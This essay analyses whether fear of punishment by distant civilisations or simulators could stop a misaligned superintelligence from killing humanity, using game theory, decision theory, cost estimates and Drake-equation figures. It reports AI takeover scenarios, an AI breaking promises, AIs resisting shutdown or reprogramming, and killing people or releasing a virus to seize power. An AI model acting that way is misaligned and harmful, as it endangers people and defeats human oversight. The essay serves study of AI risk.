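# Would distant civilisations deter an AI from turning on humanity?

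## The argument that distant civilisations deter an AI from harming humans

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task, and it is misaligned if its aims differ from those its makers intended. Researchers who worry about a misaligned superintelligence often expect it to kill or dispossess humanity, since people occupy matter and energy that it could put to other uses, and many of them see little hope of bargaining with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain why in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI, still weak enough for people to shut down, that promises humanity a good share of the universe in return for the chance to grow. They expect the AI to break its promise once it has grown. It would probably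 not value promise-keeping for its own sake, since human honour is an evolved shortcut that suited people who dealt with each other repeatedly, and by then no human could punish it for the breach.

According to the deterrence argument, the universe is very large and may hold other civilisations, or other AIs, that are much stronger than anything that comes out of Earth and may be watching how an AI treats humans. If enough of them would punish an AI that destroyed its helpless makers, or would refuse to deal with it, then even an AI that cared nothing for people would have a selfish reason to leave humans alive.

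### The prisoner's dilemma and the player who always cooperates

Game theorists study the temptation to exploit others with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Defecting means gaining at the expense of a party that is cooperating. Here, it means an AI killing or dispossessing humans. The payoffs run from 0 (worst) to 3 (best).

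| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 for you, 2 for the other | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
| **You defect** | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other player does: 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players can work this out, and if both act on it, they get 1 point each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The points measure whatever a player wants, so altruistic players with the same payoffs face the same problem as selfish ones.

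The usual solutions to the prisoner's dilemma make one player's choice depend on the other's. Players who meet repeatedly can punish a betrayal in the next round. Players who meet only once can do something similar if each can read the other's mind. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows how, using programs that receive each other's source code before they move. The simplest program, CooperateBot, always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot, and two FairBots cooperate with each other even if their programmers wrote them in different languages.

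FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gets 2 points when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and fix it with a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with every opponent, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3 points. This is harsh but hard to fault within the game, because CooperateBot's move does not depend on its opponent's, and PrudentBot would gain nothing by cooperating with it.

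That conclusion changes if other players check how an agent treats CooperateBot. FairBot and PrudentBot do not, so an agent can exploit CooperateBot without losing their cooperation. Suppose an agent expects one in ten of the players it meets to be a CooperateBot, while the other nine cooperate only with agents that cooperate with both them and CooperateBots. An agent that cooperates with everybody averages 2 points a game. An agent that exploits the CooperateBots gets 3 points from each of them and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.2. The agent therefore does better by cooperating with CooperateBots, even though they still cannot retaliate.

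### Do humans fit the description?

An unconditional cooperator is an agent that cooperates whatever the other side does, by choice or because it cannot retaliate. Humans do not cooperate unconditionally by choice. The claim is that they would be unable to retaliate against a superintelligence, so nothing they did in response to its conduct would matter to it.

Humanity also resembles CooperateBot before the AI is strong. People might in principle build or release only those AIs that would later treat them well, which would give an AI a reason to be of that kind, but they would have to be able to tell the kinds apart. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a customer who cannot tell a working used car from a broken one. Once the dealers notice, they bring out the broken cars. An AI looking back on its release could conclude that its makers would have released it whatever it was going to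 do, in which case their choice, like CooperateBot's, did not depend on its intentions.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a much less cooperative relationship. They model humans and human-level AIs under present law, which treats an AI as the property of the company that made it. The company's strongest incentive is to switch off or reprogram even a partly misaligned system, since an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has a matching incentive to resist, which prompts humans to try harder. In their model, each side's dominant strategy, the one that gives it the best outcome whatever the other does, is to disempower or destroy the other. Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue, so that trade becomes worth more to both sides than war.

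The two pictures apply at different times. While people can still stop an AI, they are not unconditional cooperators, and Salib and Goldstein are right that they may well strike first. Once the AI has a secure lead, the outcome depends only on what it chooses, and the deterrence argument is about that choice. If the AI had disarmed people who were about to delete it, an outside judge who knew the whole history might accept that it had acted in self-defence. But it is hard to see how self-defence would justify killing them after they had lost.

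### The premises

Set out in order, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. Other technological civilisations, or AIs descended from them, exist.
2. Enough of them would punish, or refuse to deal with, an AI that exploited beings unable to defend themselves.
3. Their response can reach the AI, or can bear on its choice by some route that needs no contact.
4. The AI knows or suspects this, and cares about what it stands to lose.
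5. Nothing outweighs that loss, whether the gain from taking what humans have or the influence of other civilisations with contrary wishes.

If all five premises hold, a misaligned superintelligence does better by sparing humans. The AI need not be certain of any of them. A modest suspicion may be enough if it gives up little by sparing humans, though how modest depends on the losses and risks involved. The premises also depend on each other. Even a galaxy full of civilisations would deter the AI only if some of them minded what happened on Earth and could at some point affect the AI.

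Suppose that civilisation A is weak, B is stronger and discovers A, and C is stronger still and will one day discover B. Humanity is in A's position, and a misaligned AI is in B's. When a strong civilisation meets a weaker one, it can share, which gives each of them 2 points, or take what it likes, which gives it 3 and the weaker one 0. If B expected never to meet anyone else, it would take. But suppose C will treat B as B has treated A. Taking then gives B 3 points from A and later 0 from C, for a total of 3, while sharing gives it 2 from each, for a total of 4. B therefore does better by sharing, although A has done nothing to bring this about. The online essay *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation in game theory* calls this pattern "vertical reciprocity", in which one is kind to the weak as insurance against the strong.

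But universal selfishness is just as stable as universal kindness. If every civilisation takes whatever it can, C will rob B however B behaved, so B may as well rob A. No single civilisation gains by departing from either pattern. Every civilisation except perhaps the very strongest does better under the kinder one, but that alone does not show that civilisations have settled on it.

C shares with a well-behaved B only because it expects to meet a stronger D that will judge C in turn, and the same applies to D and each stronger civilisation. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would have nobody to fear and so no reason to share. If the others knew which one it was, the civilisation just below it would gain nothing by behaving well, then neither would the one below that, and so on until none had a reason to share. The argument therefore requires every civilisation to have some doubt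 about whether a stronger one exists.

To keep A safe, D must also know what B did to A before C arrived, so that it can distinguish a robbery from a punishment. Suppose D punishes every robbery it hears of. Then C does better to share with B even when B has robbed A, because D would punish C for robbing B. B therefore has nothing to fear from C, and A is unprotected.

### Where the idea came from

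In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) dates the first attempts to persuade a future AI not to kill people to 2007. That year, J. Storrs Hall wrote the preface to his book *Beyond AI* as a letter to future machines, urging them to keep the consciences humans had given them because a conscience would help them cooperate with other AIs. Rolf Nelson, also in 2007, proposed deterring a rogue AI by making it doubt whether it was in a simulation.

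Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* centres on the bargain with distant minds. An AI named 9-tsiak wakes in the galactic core more than two billion years ago and reasons that it is very unlikely to be the first superintelligence in a universe already 12.8 billion years old. Any older one could crush it, so it simulates such an "Older Brother" and negotiates with it. The simulated Brother points out that it too woke up without knowing whether it was first, so it had the same fear. They agree that the stronger of any two superintelligences will respect the weaker one's values.

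Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to spare biological civilisations too, because an AI cannot exist if someone has wiped out the species that would have built it. 9-tsiak objects that nonexistent beings have no leverage, and that an Older Brother who did exist would no longer have any reason to carry out his threat. Older Brother answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver foresees that the traveller will pay on arrival, when paying no longer gains him anything. Only a traveller who would pay anyway gets home. 9-tsiak gives in, and the story ends in 2114 with a human asking why the sky has always been so quiet.

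Readers soon raised objections to the bargain. One commenter noted that it assumes diminishing returns. An AI that values each additional paperclip as much as the last would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half, so it would have little use for insurance. Another pointed out that an AI considering the offer already exists, so it needs to make peace only with rivals that also exist, and it could attack young civilisations to stop them from producing new ones. A third problem bears directly on humanity, because the bargain protects species that have yet to build a superintelligence, and 9-tsiak's own makers have already built theirs. They might be able to build another, but that gives 9-tsiak as much reason to kill them as to spare them.

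Alexey Turchin turned the idea into a message for AIs to read. It addresses a "Young AI", one that has started to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, and gives about forty reasons to preserve humanity. Many are in the style of Pascal's wager, where a small chance of a very large loss should outweigh a trivial gain. He asks for little, since one millionth of the resources of an AI that ruled a galaxy would equal the energy of 100,000 stars. One objection is that such wagers cancel out, because some equally unlikely possibility must favour killing everyone. Turchin answers that the two choices are not symmetrical, because an AI that spares people today can still kill them tomorrow, while extinction is final. This gives the AI a reason to wait only while it is unsure, and a superintelligence might not stay unsure for long. When Turchin (2017) posted the first public version, a reader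 objected that someone pleading for his life is an unreliable source on whether sparing him benefits the listener. Turchin estimated that publishing the text improved humanity's chances by on the order of 1%.

In 2023 a small group, most of them academics, wrote an open letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. Among many other appeals, they argued that treating people well could show alien civilisations that the AI was a trustworthy partner. They added that aliens might be able to tell an undisturbed humanity from people the AI had recreated after killing the rest. The weak point is the inference from how an AI treats humans to how it would treat aliens. An AI could rob those who cannot resist and still deal honestly with its equals, as many people in history have done.

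*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* (2025) proposes sending a radio message asking other civilisations to treat an AI better if it treated its creators well, and promising that humans will do the same for their AIs. Commenters objected that interstellar distances and energy costs make reception extremely unlikely. A defender of the plan replied that reception mattered little, because the broadcast was meant to influence the AI. He compared it to shouting out of an open window that a man named Jack is in the room and about to kill you. You do not know whether there are police in the street, but you hope to affect Jack's decision. The analogy works only if Jack knows no more than you do about who is in the street.

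### Ways of choosing, ways of responding

An AI's decision theory, the general rule it uses to choose actions, partly determines how it would weigh minds it may never meet. Three decision theories matter for the argument.

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. An AI that follows this theory will take account of a distant civilisation only if the AI's conduct could change what that civilisation does and the civilisation's actions could affect something the AI values.

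Evidential decision theory recommends the act that an agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. An AI that follows this theory might spare humans because its own restraint would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere, some stronger than it is, also show restraint.

Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation. An AI reasoning this way would choose as if it did not yet know whether it would be the strong party or the weak one, and might conclude that the strong should spare the weak.

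A causal decision theorist who expects to meet C has enough reason to be careful with A, so deterrence does not depend on the more exotic decision theories. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the related argument that AIs can cooperate by reading each other's source code while following only causal decision theory. Evidential and updateless decision theories become important when the parties will never meet.

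Distant civilisations may also differ in how they respond to defectors. A punisher uses its own resources to make a defector worse off. Older Brother is one, since he threatens to destroy any AI that has not made the right commitments. A reciprocator cooperates only with those who cooperate, which is closer to the behaviour requested in the proposed broadcast. Reciprocators are easier to believe in, because refusing to trade usually takes fewer resources than fighting, and a civilisation could refuse out of prudence, thinking that an AI which betrayed its makers might betray its trading partners. But reciprocators have less power to deter. A punisher can take away what an AI has, while being shunned does no harm to an AI that already controls everything it can reach and wants nothing that others could supply. However, an AI might adopt a policy of ignoring threats of punishment so that nobody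 gains by making them.

The response might reach the AI by contact. Two expanding civilisations eventually meet, or one detects the other from far away, and they may then fight, trade or close the border between them. The three-civilisation case uses this route, which requires no unusual ideas about rationality. It does require that a record of the AI's conduct survive the journey, and that some civilisation be near enough and strong enough to act on it.

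One version of the argument relies on correlated decisions and requires no contact between civilisations. It derives from an old argument for cooperating even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which Barasz and colleagues quote from the game theorist Howard. Howard argues that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reason alike, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. They will therefore either both defect and get 1 each or both cooperate and get 2 each, so each should cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call it controversial to suppose that similar minds are enough for this. Here, the argument would link an AI on Earth to powerful agents elsewhere that face the same choice about how to treat the weak. Humans reason quite differently and have no comparable choice to make, so they would not be part of this cooperation and would benefit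 only because they happen to be the weak party on Earth.

The remaining way for a distant civilisation to deter the AI is through simulation. It could run artificial worlds in which a similar AI has its makers at its mercy, and reward the AIs that spare them. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a world would have something to gain by sparing humans, even if every real civilisation were too far away to reach it.

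## How large a risk of punishment would change an AI's choice

An AI that cares nothing for humans will spare them only if killing them costs it more, on average, than it gains. To compare the two, let 1 stand for everything the AI would end up with if it killed humans and nobody ever objected. Let P be the chance that some civilisation punishes it for the killing, L the share of everything it would then lose, and C the share it gives up by sparing humans. Killing them leaves the AI with 1 − P × L on average, and sparing them leaves it with 1 − C. It therefore does better to spare them if

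P × L > C

If punishment would take everything the AI has, L is 1 and any chance of punishment greater than C is enough to change its choice. If punishment would take only a hundredth of that, the chance must be greater than 100 times C.

Some civilisations might instead punish an AI for sparing humans. If Q is the chance of that, and the loss is the same, the condition becomes (P − Q) × L > C. Civilisations that would attack the AI in either case add the same amount to P and to Q, so they don't affect its choice.

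For punishment through contact, P is the product of four chances, each of which assumes that the ones before it hold:

- a civilisation exists that the AI will one day meet;
- that civilisation is disposed to punish the killing of the defenceless;
- it learns what the AI did;
- it is strong enough to act on what it has learned.

P shrinks quickly when several probabilities are multiplied together. Four probabilities of 50% give about 6%, and four of 10% give one in 10,000.

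In an online discussion, a defender of the deterrence argument roughly estimated the risk. He thinks a young AI should see at least a 10% chance that it is in a simulation and about a 10% chance that it will meet aliens, and in each case a 10% chance that preserving humans makes a difference. Each possibility adds about 1%, so sparing humans would remove a risk of about 2% to the AI's survival.

These are guesses, and contact accounts for only half of the total. The 0.1 is the chance that the last three items on the list all hold. If they were equally likely, each would need a chance of about 46%, which is high for something like news of a killing reaching another civilisation across interstellar space.

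### What sparing humans costs

The same defender suggested that the AI could house everyone in a space station made from 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. That is about a billionth of Earth's volume, or roughly 125 cubic metres of material per person. This amount is negligible for an AI that plans to spread between galaxies, so it would mostly lose time by looking after people.

Space is expanding, so galaxies are constantly passing beyond the reach of anything that sets out from Earth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) uses the term "affectable universe" for the part that a civilisation can still influence. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) estimates that waiting a year reduces it by about one part in five billion. An AI that waited a year would therefore lose the chance to reach about four galaxies,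 and one that waited a month would lose about a third of a galaxy.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, move people into them, and then continue expanding. To leave Earth intact, it would have to do more of its early growth elsewhere in the solar system, which he thinks would probably take less than a year longer. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources either way. At Ord's rate, it would take five years of delay to lose a billionth, so the estimate holds even if the delays are several times longer than Greenblatt expects.

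Keeping people only as uploads, which are working computer models of their brains, might use as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources. That corresponds to a delay of about two days.

The table starts from the 1% chance of punishment through contact and lowers the four chances that make it up together. It assumes that the AI would lose everything if punished, that nobody would punish it for sparing humans, and that it values each additional galaxy equally. Each entry shows whether the AI would do better to give up what its column describes.

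| Each of the four chances | Chance of punishment | Uploads (a trillionth) | Shelters (a month's delay) | Earth left intact (a billionth) | Half the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1 in 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10 times lower | 1 in a million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 times lower | 1 in 10 billion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1,000 times lower | 1 in 100 trillion | No | No | No | No |

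The defender could be wrong by a factor of ten on every count and still have enough to protect Earth, but not by a factor of a thousand, and estimates of how many civilisations exist differ by much more than that. If even one of the four chances is zero, the others make no difference.

No row in the table comes close to justifying a sacrifice of half the reachable universe, which would require more than a 50% chance of losing everything. An AI that accepted the 1% figure would give up at most 1% of the reachable universe, which is still 200 million galaxies. Proposals for influencing an AI usually involve far smaller concessions. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, hopes only that the AI will leave humanity alive on Earth.

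### The cheapest way to satisfy a punisher

An AI worried about punishment would look for the least it could do to avoid it. A sceptic in the same online discussion pointed out that the AI could kill everyone and keep a record of their genomes and brain structure, in case anyone arrived who wanted humans back. He compared this to wiping out bacteria when you know you could recreate anything useful they might have provided.

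The defender answered that scanning brains would take a lot of a very young AI's resources. The AI might have to keep people alive until it had more, and by then it would have less use for their atoms. The sceptic thought the AI would have enough resources to freeze or chemically preserve brains from the start.

If a record would satisfy every likely punisher, the risk of punishment gives the AI a reason to keep a record but no reason to keep anyone alive. The risk protects living people only if there is some extra chance that a punisher would accept their survival but not a record. One chance in ten billion is more than enough if keeping people alive only delays the AI by a month and punishment would take everything it has. The same comparison applies to each further step, from shelters to an intact Earth and then to a share of the stars. The more the AI would have to give up, the greater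 the chance must be that punishers would insist on that step.

### Humans as a danger to the AI

An AI that was indifferent to people, and had no outside reason to spare them, would still gain by killing them. It could burn the biosphere for fuel and launch its probes slightly sooner, which would bring a few more galaxies within reach. It could also take the much greater energy of the Sun. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched the planet. Greenblatt agrees that an all-powerful AI with no motive to keep humans alive would eventually kill them all. But these gains come mostly from moving faster, and his estimate of the delay already includes them.

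A bigger risk for the AI is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that surviving humans produce a rival that takes half of everything. The AI's expected loss is then one two-millionth of everything, which is 500 times the billionth it would give up by leaving Earth intact. The AI could reduce the danger by confiscating advanced computers and monitoring how people used the rest. But if human weakness were its only protection, this risk could easily be the largest part of C.

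The danger is greatest while the AI is still taking power. If killing most people would raise its chance of success by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up the equivalent of 1% of everything it hopes to gain. That loss is enough to offset the defender's whole estimate of the risk from aliens. An increase of two percentage points would offset the risk from simulations as well.

It is unclear whether mass killing would help an AI take control. Greenblatt notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI might do better to gain control gradually than to provoke a desperate response. Several readers thought the comparison misleading, because coup leaders usually want a population to govern and an AI would not. An AI that could already rely on robots might find it simpler to release a deadly virus than to spend years on careful politics.

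His overall estimates reflect this difference between taking power and using it. He guesses there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from some concern of its own or because others would compensate it. He gives compensation roughly 60% of the weight. A small motive would usually be enough to save people from industrial expansion, but he does not expect it to protect them much if killing them would help the AI take power.

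If an AI takes over, he puts the chance that industrial expansion causes human extinction at 15%. The takeover itself adds about 5%, and the possibility that the AI actively wants to kill people adds about 4%, for a total of roughly 25%. Including disasters that leave survivors, he estimates that about half of humanity would die on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and he later became somewhat more pessimistic about industrial expansion.

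Deterrence is awkwardly timed because killing people is most useful to an AI during the takeover, when it has hardly begun to look for other civilisations. Killing becomes less useful at each later stage, as the AI learns more about them. Its most dangerous choice therefore depends on the chance it assigns to punishment at that early stage, however many civilisations there really are. Ignorance might make it cautious, but it might also give more weight to the clear threat from people trying to switch it off than to aliens it is unsure about.

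### What kind of goal the AI has

One of Greenblatt's readers objected that a billionth of the universe is still at least one galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI that cared slightly about humans might well prefer the galaxy, just as someone who much prefers peaches to apples may never buy an apple. This is a good objection to relying on an AI's kindness, but it has less force against deterrence, because the possible loss grows with the AI's prospects. If an AI values each galaxy as much as the last (its utility is linear in resources), a 1% chance of losing all 20 billion is as bad as the certain loss of 200 million. That is far more than the four galaxies it loses in a year's delay.

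The reply assumes that a punisher could take a fixed proportion of what the AI had. If the punisher could only destroy one galaxy, a 1% chance of punishment would be an expected loss of a hundredth of a galaxy, and the AI would not wait even a month to avoid it.

By contrast, even a very small P might deter an AI with a bounded goal. If the resources of a single galaxy can give it everything it wants, it can give up Earth, or half the reachable universe, and lose almost nothing it values, while a punisher could still take away everything. But this AI would be just as worried about a rival built by humans, which could also take everything from it. It would compare the risk from distant civilisations with the risk from people, who are much closer.

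Impatience weakens deterrence in two ways. An AI that valued each year 5% less than the one before would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.4%, millions of times the loss from galaxies alone. It would also give almost no weight to distant punishment, because at that rate a year that is a thousand years away counts for less than a billion-billionth of the present one. If contact were a hundred million years away, a discount of one part in a million a year would be enough to make it irrelevant. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal from humans, so the AIs that distant punishment cannot deter may be somewhat less likely to need deterring.

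Competition between AIs could have a similar effect. If several were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down, one that paused to protect people might lose much of its share to the others.

### The charge that this is a Pascal's wager

Pascal's wager relied on an infinite reward, but an AI cannot lose more than everything it has, so L never exceeds 1. Once the chance of punishment falls below the share of its resources the AI would give up by sparing humans, even the harshest punishment would not make sparing them worthwhile. Acting on a 2% risk would also not be unusual, since people insure their houses against smaller ones.

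The charge is much stronger if the chance of punishment is one in ten billion. An AI could then think of many equally unlikely possibilities, some of which would favour killing people, and it might have no idea whether P was larger than Q. Turchin's answer is that an AI can spare people now and kill them later, but this helps only if the AI expects to learn which is larger and people pose little danger to it in the meantime.

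One of Greenblatt's readers made the related point that aliens who might reward an AI for preserving humans could want different things. Some might want a living population with a star of its own. Others might prefer a pristine frozen copy to people whose descendants had spent millions of years in poor conditions, or might want humans only as curiosities. The reader accepted that an AI had some reason to preserve humanity just in case, but doubted that this reason was more than 50% likely to save people from something like death. He would have put the chance below 1% if he had been more certain of his own reasoning.

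Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for humans as killing them. He gave a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile for an AI to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive, if the AI cared about such trade and nobody was offering more for another outcome. Both conditions are large assumptions, and the second excludes most of what the reader was worried about.

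### Restraint without a distant punisher

Living humans might also be worth something to the AI. If so, their value is subtracted from C. If that value is greater than what the AI loses by keeping them, C is negative and the AI spares them even if it is alone in the universe. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that this could happen under surprisingly weak conditions.

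His model concerns a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare but wants zinc, which humans own and produce. While governments can still punish theft without unacceptable losses, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong for governments to punish but has equally strong rivals, it takes only part of what people have, because they can move some of their production to a rival's territory. If people have nowhere to go, the AI can still gain by taxing them and leaving them enough to make production worthwhile.

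Suppose that seizing everything brings the AI S now but only s in each later period, because people then have little reason to produce. Taxing them brings T in every period. If δ is the value it places on a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now, taxing is at least as good as seizing everything when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S at 10, T at 6 and s at 2, the AI will tax people if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

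Even an AI with only one opportunity to take from people might pay them in advance, because they could otherwise refuse to produce a surplus for it to steal. The worst outcome requires that humans cannot punish the AI, that they cannot leave, and that it cares little about the future. Even if one of these conditions is not met, humans may still do badly. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave them, and argues only that it would have a selfish reason to keep its slaves healthy and productive.

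The weak point is Thompson's assumption that people are worth keeping as producers. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some work to others. A superintelligence might leave zinc production to humans and use its computing power for harder problems. But people need land, food and sunlight, and an AI that could use these to run machines might get more zinc by replacing people. Cars replaced horses in much the same way, and the number of horses fell sharply. Many of the remaining horses are kept because people like having them around.

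Turchin has suggested other uses for humans. According to proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021), he thinks they could live inside simulations of the past that help an AI work out why there is no sign of alien life, and that they would be useful in a war with another civilisation. Stored records or uploads might serve these purposes equally well.

Thompson's reasons for restraint are therefore strongest while the AI still depends on human labour. Once machines can do all the work, the AI gains little from people and loses little by sparing them, so the fear of punishment could decide whether it spares them.

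## How many technological civilisations there may be

The chance that an AI would be punished through contact depends first on whether there is anyone for it to meet. Nobody has found a civilisation beyond Earth. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi found this odd and asked his colleagues where everybody was. As Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about a hundred times older than that, so any spacefaring species that arose early has had plenty of time to get here. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that one would have arrived by now and the apparent emptiness of space.

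The expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which gives a rough figure for N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect at any one time:

N = R × p × e × l × i × c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, p the fraction of them with planets, and e the number of habitable planets around each star with planets. Life starts on a fraction l of those habitable planets, becomes intelligent on a fraction i of the planets with life, and becomes detectable on a fraction c of the planets with intelligent life. L is the number of years for which a civilisation stays detectable. If ten stars form each year, each star has one habitable planet, l, i and c are each one tenth, and civilisations stay detectable for 10,000 years, then N is 100.

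Spahn and Teufl (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* that astronomers can observe only the first three of these factors. The other four are guesses based on one planet. Some writers choose a number that sounds modest. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, Naudé (2023) reasons that if intelligent life arises on only 1% of suitable planets, a figure no evidence supports, the universe must hold billions of civilisations, and he concludes that humanity is almost certainly not alone. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) goes further in its optimistic case and sets all three fractions to 1, which means every Earth-like habitable planet eventually produces a technological species.

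### Why single estimates mislead

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from treating guesses about how common civilisations are as if they were known. They illustrate this with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors. If every factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion, the galaxy should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10⁴³.

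Now suppose that each factor could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average of each is still 0.1, and the average number of civilisations is still 100. But a few combinations of high values account for much of that average. In many others, two or three factors are close to zero, so the product is tiny. When Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

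They then applied the method to the real equation. Published estimates of N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy, run from 0.0003 to 100 million. When they combined randomly chosen published values for each factor, the median was 100, but there was a 30% chance that N was below 1, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe, the part from which light has had time to reach us, was 10%.

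Sandberg and colleagues' own estimates give more weight to ignorance about how life begins. Chemists do not know how non-living matter first produced something that could copy itself and evolve. If this required a particular long molecule to form by accident, the waiting time would rise exponentially with the molecule's length and could be far longer than the age of the universe. The estimates therefore use a range for the rate at which life begins that covers hundreds of orders of magnitude, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet. This gives an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, a median of 0.32, a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

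Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, but this does not show that life starts easily. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains that if intelligence needs several slow steps after life begins, observers will arise only on planets where life happened to start early. They would therefore find an early start in their own planet's past whether life was common or extremely rare.

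The width of the range is still a judgement, and a chemist who thought life close to inevitable would reject it. But the result depends little on other assumptions. With every other factor at the most optimistic value in the literature, Sandberg and colleagues still find a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Making life ten billion times easier to start has only a small effect, because the range extends down by much more than a factor of ten billion.

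They also work out how much different kinds of negative evidence should change the figures.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at any of 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
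| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row makes by far the largest difference, and it depends on the assumption that some civilisations would settle the galaxy if they could.

The AI's deterrence calculation uses the chance that at least one other civilisation exists. Although N is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude, that chance is between 15% and 61% for the observable universe once the evidence is included. This is far above the one in a billion at which the argument would begin to fail. An AI that worked out how life starts could revise its estimate sharply up or down.

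### The argument from humanity's early arrival

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) describe a more crowded universe in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They study expansionist civilisations, which Robin Hanson calls "grabby". These civilisations spread through space and visibly change what they occupy.

The model starts from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 proposal that intelligent life required a series of evolutionary steps, some of which may have been hard. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) defines a hard step as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. For example, a step that takes 100 billion years on average is hard on a planet that stays habitable for five billion. Life would complete that step on only a small fraction of such planets, by chance.

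If a planet must pass n hard steps in order, its chance of finishing within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. Doubling the time therefore doubles the chance if there is one hard step, but multiplies it by 2⁶, or 64, if there are six. Cancer follows the same pattern. It typically appears after a single cell has accumulated six or seven unlikely mutations, so it becomes much more common with age.

On the few planets where every hard step happens, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others. The gaps in Earth's history can therefore be used to estimate n, the number of hard steps. Complex life could evolve on Earth for roughly 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain. If this remaining time is a typical gap, there were about four hard steps. Using the gap of about 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and life appearing suggests twelve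 or thirteen instead. Hanson and colleagues take six as their middle value and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

These numbers make humanity look early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last two thousand times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times the chance of producing a civilisation. Nearly all civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would appear after today, unless there are both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years.

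They explain our early date with a deadline. If expansionist civilisations will soon fill the universe and stop new ones from arising in their territory, then anyone who looks out at an empty sky must have arrived before that happened. In their model, expansionist civilisations appear at random places, at a rate that follows the power law. Each spreads in every direction at the same constant speed until it meets another, and none dies out by itself. The model needs only three numbers:

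- The power n comes from the history of life on Earth.
- The overall rate at which civilisations appear comes from humanity's date. Hanson and colleagues assume that we live at a typical time for an expansionist civilisation to begin, so if 13.8 billion years is typical, the rate must be high enough to produce them about now.
- The speed of expansion comes from the fact that we see none of them. Light from a slow-moving civilisation would arrive long before its ships, and its territory would often look larger than the full Moon. If the ships travel almost as fast as light, they arrive soon after the first sight of them, so few places are left from which anyone could see them coming. Hanson and colleagues infer a speed of more than half that of light.

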